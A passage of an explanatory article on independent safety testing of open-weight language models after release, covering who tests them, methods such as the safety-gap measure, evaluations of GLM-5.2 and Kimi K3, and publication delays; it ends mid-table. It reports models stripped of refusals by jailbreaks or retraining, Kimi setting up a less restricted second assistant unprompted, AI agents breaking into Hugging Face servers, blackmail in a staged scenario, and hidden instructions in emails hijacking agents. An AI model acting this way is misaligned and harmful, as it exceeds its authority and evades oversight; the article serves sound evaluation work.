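# Safety audits of open-weight language models after release: who does them, how long they take and why they come late

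## What is a post-release safety audit of an open-weight model?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A post-release safety audit is a test of such a model by people who did not build it, carried out after the parameters are public. The testers examine what harm the model could help someone do, how easily it can be made to stop refusing harmful requests, and how it behaves when it works on a task on its own. Timing matters more than it does for a model that stays on a company's servers, because copies downloaded before the results come out keep any fault the test finds.

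### Weights, and what a download changes

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine how the model turns a user's text into a reply. Training is the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without paying to develop it and needs only the hardware to run it.

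Most people use language models without having access to the weights. When someone writes to Claude, the model made by the US company Anthropic, the text goes to servers that Anthropic controls, which run the model and send back only the reply. A model used this way is called a hosted model. Because the company controls access to the weights, it can block a request, read the logs, close an account or replace one version of the model with another. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use.

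Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer who publishes the weights gives up most of these powers. Filters that screen requests and replies are separate programs, so a user who runs the model on a private machine can leave them off. Nobody can monitor the use of all the copies from one place or recall them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

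Download sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies that people have saved or uploaded elsewhere. A developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Some developers postpone the problem with a staged release, in which they offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

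"Open-weight" is also a weaker claim than "open-source". Most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code, so outsiders can examine the finished model in detail but know little about what went into it.

### When a test is an audit

A developer normally tests its own model before release. It knows the model best, but it also has a launch date to meet. It may then let outsiders test the model under a contract or agreement. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, have tested models before release on such terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers fixed some of the problems these bodies found. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer has a large say in the testing. The paper notes that developers usually grant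 access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Independent testers don't need a developer's invitation to test a model. With open weights they have the model itself, whereas with a hosted model they get little more than a customer does, sending questions and receiving answers under terms the company sets.

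Brundage and colleagues distinguish between evaluations and audits, though people in this field often use the two words interchangeably. They define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. In an audit, independent people verify the developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against a relevant standard, with deep access to non-public information.

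They wrote this with closed models in mind, and say that only part of it carries over to open ones. Auditors of an open model can easily be independent, because they don't need the developer's consent or money. They have all of the weights, but usually none of the training records, internal decisions or staff interviews that an auditor of a company would ask for. Auditors also mostly lack a standard to audit against. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted industry standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly. Their example is again Meta, which published the weights of its most advanced models of the time but no assessment of them against its own safety framework.

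Without a standard, a tester can report how many dangerous questions a model answers and compare that number with other models', but cannot say whether the model passes or fails. Much of what is called auditing of open-weight models is therefore third-party evaluation, meaning testing by an organization that neither built the model nor works for those who sell it. Calling this testing an audit does little harm until a developer announces that its model has passed one.

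### What the testers measure

Tests of dangerous capability measure whether a model has knowledge or skill that would help in an attack. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are generally harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also took whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most probable as its answer, even when its most likely reply was a refusal, so that refusals would not be mistaken for ignorance.

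Refusal needs a different test, using requests that a model ought to turn down. The same researchers used a language model to write 1,111 open-ended requests (283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks) and gave them to each model they studied. An automated grader then judged whether each reply complied or refused.

A model may refuse a plain request but comply with a disguised or persistent one, so testers try to manipulate it. Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, tested Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CBS News reports that within a week Mindgard had got the model to produce material on bombs, drugs and chemical weapons. This account comes from Mindgard, and Moonshot had not responded to it. This kind of test shows only that the model's refusals failed. A capability test is needed to find out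 whether the instructions would have worked.

The last item is unwanted behaviour when the model acts as an agent, using tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. The tester gives it a job with limits and records whether it stays within them. In one case involving a closed system, agents from OpenAI hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the popular site where developers publish open models. Mindgard saw something related but much smaller in Kimi. Once its refusals were gone, Kimi set up a second assistant with fewer restrictions and kept producing material without further prompting. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, was more interested in this than in the original failure. Such tests are hard to generalise from for an open-weight model, because its behaviour depends partly on the tools and software around it, and everyone who downloads it can supply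 their own.

### Modified versions and the safety gap

All these tests can give different results for the file that the developer published and for a modified version, which is a copy that someone has retrained or edited, often so that it no longer refuses requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a single search term for such copies, according to CBS News. Other users weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless task, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often fail to detect this. An evaluation of only the released version therefore leaves out the model that a determined attacker would use.

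Dombrowski and colleagues tried to put a number on the difference. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. A direct measurement would use realistic dangerous requests with answers from experts to mark against. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk, so they multiplied two quantities that they could measure:

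effective dangerous capability = share of proxy questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

safety gap = this value without safeguards − this value with safeguards

Suppose a model gets 85% of the proxy questions right. Multiplying that score by the share of dangerous requests it complies with gives about 0.04 if it complies with 5% of them and about 0.81 if it complies with 95%. The safety gap is the difference, about 0.77.

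The measurement covered two then-current model families, since replaced by newer ones. Meta's Llama-3 came in five sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 in five sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama family rose from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed these figures, but it greatly increased compliance with dangerous requests. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of them (the 70-billion-parameter Llama was an exception, with a much higher rate), while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

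In both families the gap was wider in larger models. With safeguards in place, the score stayed roughly constant across sizes, and below 0.05 for most of the Llama models, because refusal improved along with capability. Someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that a very large model was about as harmless as a very small one.

The measure is crude, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model may do worse on harmful questions than on harmless ones, in which case the product overstates the danger. The scale also does not start at zero, because guessing among four options gets a quarter of the questions right. Some modified copies scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals on harmless trivia, although others lost almost nothing. And results from two model families with ordinary refusal training cannot be assumed to hold for all models. Still, none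 of these limitations accounts for the jump in compliance from under 5% to as much as 95%, which makes a test of the intact model a poor guide to misuse.

The size of the gap depends partly on the developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes careful filtering of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, presumably because modifying a model cannot easily bring out what it never learned. It also lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities before any release. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI did test retrained versions of its gpt-oss models, and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

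### What open weights give to outsiders

Access to the weights lets an attacker modify a model, and it also lets a researcher study it. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed some 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 and identified 258 that used open models in ways that require the weights. They sorted the research uses of models into eight groups. Five are possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and continuing its general training. Two more, fine-tuning a model for a task and examining its internal workings, mostly need them. Prompting, where the researcher writes an input and reads the output, does not need the weights, and it was almost the only use in a comparison sample of 137 papers on closed models. The sample leans towards popular models and cannot show how common each use is across the field, but it does show how many kinds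 of research a hosted model rules out.

Open weights also make results easier to check, because researchers can repeat an experiment on a saved, unchanged copy of the model. Nobody can do this with a hosted model once the company retires it. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek's R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most capable of its day.

Industry has made the same case in public. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while open ones allow many teams to find and repair faults. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by early August. Hugging Face had a practical reason to agree. When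 it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards of leading closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models to help.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a reply that same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied ever seeking a ban. He rejected the letter's claim that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as a counterexample, since a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years to organise. Who gains most from access may well differ between software, which defenders can patch, and disease. Amodei wants mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to decide such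 questions.

Outside testers do not need a developer's permission to audit an open-weight model, but they do need hardware that can run it. Most of the models Miller and colleagues examined have between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters and can probably run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors and still could not put the 405-billion-parameter Llama through the full procedure; they had to write separate code and work on a compressed copy. In their data, the gap was widest for the largest models, which the fewest outsiders have the hardware to test.

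## Who tests these models, and which ones go untested?

Testing an open-weight model takes hardware, staff and a reason to do it. Government institutes, non-profits, university groups, security companies, rival developers and a few individuals publish results, but they tend to test the same models. At least six organisations have tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Public download sites host millions of models, far more than anyone can examine.

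### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the tests by CAISI and UK AISI. Both institutes can download an open-weight model like anyone else, but they also have special access to the closed models they compare it with. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. Testers without such access have to use the public versions, which have those safeguards on, and refusals can stop them from finishing a test. SaferAI, a non-profit, could not finish its cyberattack benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

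The UK government says its institute tests leading systems directly with their developers, so that the developers can fix faults before the systems are in wide use. Such special access depends on the companies' goodwill, which gives an institute some reason not to embarrass them. That goodwill matters less for a model that anyone can download.

National rivalry is the more obvious pressure on CAISI. It groups the models in its charts as American or Chinese, and its report on GLM-5.2 includes Z.ai's revenue and market value, which have no bearing on safety. Still, CAISI credited the Chinese model with resisting some attacks better than other open-weight models, and it published scores with error margins, benchmark descriptions and settings. Several of the tests are private, which keeps the questions out of training data but also prevents anyone else from rerunning them.

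Neither institute tries to test every open-weight model. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. It planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same basis, and did so jointly with CAISI. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did not block the tasks. According to MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), a separate US programme, in which the government reviews models that developers submit voluntarily, apparently excludes open-weight models.

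### Non-profits

Non-profits generally rely on grants, donations and research contracts. Once a model's weights are released, they have the same access as everyone else and can study questions that a broad government assessment leaves out. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, studied the period between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the resulting report of October 2026, in which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks.

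A non-profit that works with the developer gives up some of this freedom. METR (2025), one such non-profit, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b into a dangerous model. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had decided in advance which kinds it would consider. Each had to bear on catastrophic risk, concern either additional tests or better elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can), and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR calls this scope intentionally narrow. Outsiders who test the published weights can ignore such limits, but they lose the chance to make recommendations to the developer before release.

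Auditors and developers can also become close by writing rules together. The Next Web reported that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. In November 2026 the company produced one for open-weight models in general with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a developer should identify, measure and reduce the risks of a release. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai. Auditors can measure a model against the framework's "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes taken from an earlier document that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. But if Concordia uses the framework to audit a Z.ai model, it will be assessing a
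company that helped it write the rules.

### Universities and collaborations

University researchers mostly rely on salaries and research grants, and they are free to choose which models to test. Two evaluations from 2026 show how differently they can direct their effort.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, compares a handful of prominent models across several kinds of input and output. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, is an open-weight model that handles images as well as text. The report's 21 authors include researchers from Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, Deakin University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Because the study also covers GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, readers can compare an open-weight model with closed ones under one team's methods.

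*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers 72 models, 46 of them open-weight, but tests only their safety when they control a robot that attends to patients. The median violation rate was 72.8% among the open-weight models and 23.7% among the proprietary ones. The difference is statistically significant, but openness may not be the whole cause. The paper also examines model size and release date, and a group with many small or old models would do worse for those reasons alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a violation rate of 93.3%, about as bad as the worst open-weight models. The study gives people building care robots information about dozens of models that a government institute would never pick for testing, but it doesn't test whether any of them could help with a cyberattack.

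*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger collaboration, involving people from more than twenty universities, companies and other organisations, including Stanford and Hugging Face. They studied other people's evaluations rather than testing models themselves. Some members had contributed to models or evaluations that the study covered. The group disclosed this and says it treated all the material by the same procedure. Academic authorship therefore doesn't guarantee independence from the industry, because people who know enough to evaluate these models have often helped build some.

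### One person with rented access

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a personal computer. Ajay Agarwal, who publishes as Anzen Research, tested it through hosting services. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) is an evaluation rather than an audit by the definitions of Brundage and colleagues, because Agarwal had no access to Moonshot's internal records.

Agarwal tested the model through two services. Moonshot's own service ran it with step-by-step reasoning on and the company's filter active. Together, a company that hosts the published weights, ran it with reasoning off and no filter. The results differed widely. In a staged scenario where it could use blackmail, the model misbehaved in 4% of runs through Moonshot and in 22% to 26% through Together, depending on how the replies were graded. It scored 0.94 on a test of honesty under pressure through Moonshot and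 about 0.51 through Together. It seemed to refuse 70% of harmless requests through Moonshot, compared with 4% through Together, but most of the apparent refusals through Moonshot were blank replies caused by the filter.

Agarwal concludes that any single figure for K3 is misleading, which seems right. But the design cannot show what caused the differences, because the filter and the reasoning setting changed at the same time. A third run with reasoning on and no filter would have helped separate their effects.

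Working alone, Agarwal tried to make the results credible by classifying 100 replies by hand to check the automated graders, inviting Moonshot to respond and putting most of the records online. Agarwal describes all the logs as public at the top of the report, but further down the report shows that the collection lacks K3's individual answers to the biology and cybersecurity questions. Outsiders therefore cannot check those two scores answer by answer.

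Agarwal used OpenAI's models for comparison and as graders, and sent them questions from a biology benchmark. OpenAI revoked the access key for "prohibitive biological use". The completed results seem unaffected, but a test of an open-weight model can still depend on a closed one, whose owner can cut off the tester.

### Companies with something to sell

Security companies fund tests from their own revenue or run them for clients. Many have the skills of real attackers, and they can test models in batches. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), working for the network equipment company Cisco, used automated attacks on eight open-weight models and found weaknesses in all of them. But these companies also sell protection, so alarming results help their sales.

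*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) discloses that Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, commissioned and published it, and that another company, Superagent, wrote it. Superagent first ran well-known public benchmarks on refusal, resistance to manipulation, protection of secrets and accuracy. On a scale where 100 is safest, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra both scored 94, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 79.

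Superagent then used an AI agent to invent new attacks and adapt them to each model. It counted an attack as successful if the forbidden material appeared in either the model's answer or the reasoning returned with it, whereas the public benchmarks grade only the answer. This time 6 of 60 attempts succeeded against Claude, 27 of 64 against Kimi, 31 of 63 against Nemotron and 40 of 63 against DeepSeek. Superagent found that a model can refuse in its answer while working through the forbidden request in its reasoning. This matters to anyone who runs one of these models, because many systems display or store the reasoning.

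The second test is less convincing as a ranking, for reasons Ubicloud discloses. It rests on about a dozen attempts per model in each category, and a rerun would produce different attacks. Superagent also reached Claude through Anthropic's service, which may add its own protections, but tested the open-weight models in a form closer to the bare model. Ubicloud suggests that this difference explains most of the gap, and uses it to argue for adding a layer of protection around open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.8, which came first in both tests, also helped to run the study and write it up.

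Rival developers have the best equipment for testing one another's models and the strongest reason to find fault. Many publish such results as comparisons when they announce their own new models. They also have a stake in the debate over open-weight models. After Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The warning may be correct, but OpenAI could lose paying customers to GLM-5.3.

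Open weights limit the damage a biased tester can do because others can repeat the test, but only if the tester publishes the prompts and settings.

### Three evaluations of GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 offers a chance to see how far different evaluators agree, since two governments and a non-profit tested the same release.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | SaferAI, as reported by The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | General ability, cyberattacks, hijacking of agents, refusals | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks and biology |
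| Access | Downloaded weights on its own cloud servers | A host other than Z.ai | Not stated |
| Cyber capability | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on long ones | A few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Refusals | Most openly malicious cyber requests, but no exploit-writing tasks | Safeguards hardly interfered | None |

CAISI ran the widest range of tests. It used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its own users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to make sure that its set-up worked. To place models on a single scale, it assumes that each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that

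probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, which for overall capability came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It then scales these values so that a 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) in overall capability and close to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capability.

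UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest needed some technical background and the hardest needed ten or more years' experience in cybersecurity. AISI also used simulated computer networks in which the model had to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on the network exercises than on the short tasks, but AISI trusts this comparison less because it has fewer such exercises. AISI made no special effort to elicit the model's best performance, and thinks its results slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do.

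The security company Irregular reached a similar view of the model's level. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* ranks the model roughly with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, although it often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the break-in. The agreement is reassuring because the testers used largely different tasks. However, CAISI ran its tests in Inspect, a software framework that UK AISI maintains, so the testers are not entirely separate.

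Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it on a par with leading US models. Their more favourable findings need not contradict the later results, because they tested the model on investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities, which are narrower skills than carrying an attack through to the end.

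CAISI's results cast doubt on Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 falls between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a well-known public coding benchmark and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private benchmark, which Z.ai could not have trained on, they scored 42% and 61%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results for cyberattacks, hijacking or refusals, so outside testers supplied most of the public evidence on those subjects.

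SaferAI's and CAISI's results on refusals seem to contradict each other, mostly because the two organizations asked different questions. SaferAI reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or biology tasks it was given, while CAISI calls the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed. CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which the model receives a faulty version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and builds an attack on it over up to 300 messages. GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks, which don't state any bad intent.

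SaferAI's cyber result is consistent with this if its tasks resembled those from ExploitBench. That seems likely, since SaferAI used a capability benchmark, though The Next Web does not give the wording of the prompts. GLM-5.2 apparently responds more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work itself. If so, it would rarely refuse an attacker who leaves out the purpose.

The findings of CAISI and SaferAI match less closely in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than the US models but less often than other Chinese ones, so it refused some. SaferAI's tasks were "dual-use", meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, and a model may well accept all of those while refusing some of CAISI's questions. Confirming this would require comparing the two sets of questions.

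CAISI's word "mixed" also covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, hoping that a model working for a user will read and obey them. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2, although attacks tailored to the model did better. This good result does not weaken SaferAI's finding, because a model can resist instructions from strangers and still help its own user do harm.

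CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and describes its figures as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The disagreement over how much GLM-5.2 refuses hardly matters for an attacker who can edit the weights and so remove the refusals.

### How much of the field gets tested

Most open-weight models get far less attention than this. The best recent measure comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing practices, designed largely for closed models, don't account for the particular risks of open weights, and they propose four "proportional evaluation" practices. Only one of the 37 families met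 all four, and most met none.

This does not mean that most of the families went untested, since a developer can publish a long table of ordinary safety scores and still meet none of the four practices. The practices are also a demanding standard, proposed by the same people who did the measuring. But the result agrees with other evidence about tests under malicious retraining, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes as uncommon in practice. It adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate rigorously the worst that a retrained model might do, which gives evaluators some excuse for leaving the test out.

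Reuel and colleagues studied who reports on the social effects of AI models, both open and closed. They gathered 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources published after a release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers reported on both their own models and other companies' models, which gives some idea of how often developers evaluate their competitors' models.

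The team searched between July and October 2025. It started from public lists of models, including rankings and trackers of new releases, then went through developers' websites by hand and used a search tool to find peer-reviewed studies. It scored each source on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
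- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content

Reuel and colleagues found a sharp division of labour between developers and third parties. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and they covered bias and environmental impact less over time. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. They could report little on the origin of the training data, the costs or the treatment of moderators, because only the developers have authoritative information on these, and publishing the weights does not supply it. In interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless these help to sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

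The study left out cooperative evaluations by bodies such as UK AISI and METR because these deal with subjects like biological weapons, so its favourable conclusions about third parties do not extend to dangerous capabilities. The team also drew its models from rankings, trackers and similar lists, so it mostly studied models that people had already noticed. Coverage of other models is presumably thinner.

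### Why the same models come up again and again

DeepSeek V4 Pro appears in the evaluations by CAISI, UK AISI, Superagent and Agarwal. In several of them it serves as a baseline, a model run on the same tests so that readers can interpret another model's score. Testers who want to compare their results with earlier work have to include the same models, so they keep testing the common baselines and don't have this reason to add a model that nobody has tested.

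Evaluators also have good reasons to begin with the most capable models. If open weights make a new kind of cyberattack possible, the strongest model is the most likely to show it. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models near the frontier to avoid burdening everyone else who publishes a model. Testing these few models repeatedly is also useful. Without repeated tests, the early results on GLM-5.2 would have left the impression that it matched the best US models.

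Commercial motives also favor well-known models. Security companies test the models their customers have heard of, and hosting companies offer the ones people want to rent. A lone researcher could test Kimi K3 because someone else was already running it. Anyone who wants to test an obscure model of the same size must first find the hardware.

The rest are hard to test because there are so many of them. Casper and colleagues list the evaluation of thousands of models as an unsolved technical problem. New models appear all the time and differ in architecture, so a test program written for one may not run on another. Tests that involve retraining are especially hard to scale because the tester has to pay for more computing power for each model. The robot study covered 72 models by keeping to a narrow subject. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 broadly, but nobody could do the same for every new release with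 today's methods.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that many of the millions of models on download sites are retrained, merged or compressed copies of a small number of originals. Test results on refusals, at least, do not carry over from an original to its copies, so testing a few famous models does not show how their copies will behave. A few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing can remove a model's safety training. No one is responsible for testing the altered copy before people use it, even when the original has been examined as thoroughly as GLM-5.2.

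## How long after release do the results appear?

Four prominent open-weight models came out between April and August 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. For each model, at least one outside evaluator published results within about a month of the weights' release, and the first results on Kimi K3 appeared before its weights did. Other evaluations of the same models took two to four months to appear.

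### Four dates

An evaluation of an open-weight model involves four dates. The developer may first offer the model as a hosted service, and later it publishes the weights. The evaluator runs its tests and then publishes a report. The publication lag is the number of days between the weights and the report:

publication lag = date of the report − date of the weights

The lag is the time from the release of a model's weights to the publication of the audit report. We count from the release of the weights because a developer can still repair or withdraw a model that is only hosted. If the report comes out before the weights, the lag is negative.

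CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has unusually clear dates. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The assessment therefore took up to 22 days and publication another 9, for a total lag of 31 days. The cover of the full report is dated 8 July, but the text includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI was apparently still editing it on the day of publication. Using the cover date would understate the lag by nine days.

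Release dates can be uncertain too. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) gives 13 June for GLM-5.2, which may be the day Z.ai first offered it as a hosted service. Axios wrote on Thursday 25 June that the model had come out the week before, which fits Tuesday 16 June better than Saturday 13 June. A three-day difference hardly matters for a lag of a month, but it does for the lags of the security companies that had results within nine days.

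In a staged release, evaluators can start before the weights are out. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which Agarwal gives as the release date. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The institutes took up to seven days from first access, and published four days before the weights were released, a publication lag of −4 days.

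Z.ai also staged the release of GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights came out three days early, on 25 August. That date comes from a company blog, noze's *GLM-5.3*, but an error of a few days would not change the comparisons below. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That was 23 days after the weights came out and 34 days after the announcement.

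### The lags compared

Some of the other dates are less exact. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published on 1 May, but did not give the model's release date. Britain's AISI puts the release five months after that of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. That suggests April, so CAISI probably published within 30 days of the release. AISI's own report on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 mentions Kimi K3 but treats its weights as not yet released, so the report dates from between 16 and 27 July.

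SaferAI's report on GLM-5.2 was public by 4 August, when a news site covered it in *Chinese AI Model GLM-5.2 Approaches Leading Systems Amid Safety Concerns* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published results on GLM-5.2 on 2 October and on GLM-5.3 on 30 October, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In late October, Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* covered the security company Irregular's results on GLM-5.3.

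The lag is hardest to measure for academic papers, because many of them test a large group of models at once. The care-robot study of 2026 covered 72 models with different release dates, so it has no single lag. The lag is a little easier to estimate for the safety-gap study that Dombrowski and colleagues published in 2025, which included Qwen-2.5. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how widely people use open language models, dates Qwen-2.5 to September 2024, so the lag for that model was between 3 and 15 months.

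In the table, a range means that only the month or an approximate date is available, "≤" marks an upper limit, and a dash marks a missing date.

| Evaluator | Model | First hosted | Weights public | Tests run | Report published | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues (research organisation) | Qwen-2.5 | — | September 2024 | — | 2025 | 3–15 months |
| CAISI (government) | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | — | January, 28 May and August 2025 | — | 30 September 2025 | 242–272, 125 and 30–60 |
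| CAISI (government) | Kimi K2 Thinking | — | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
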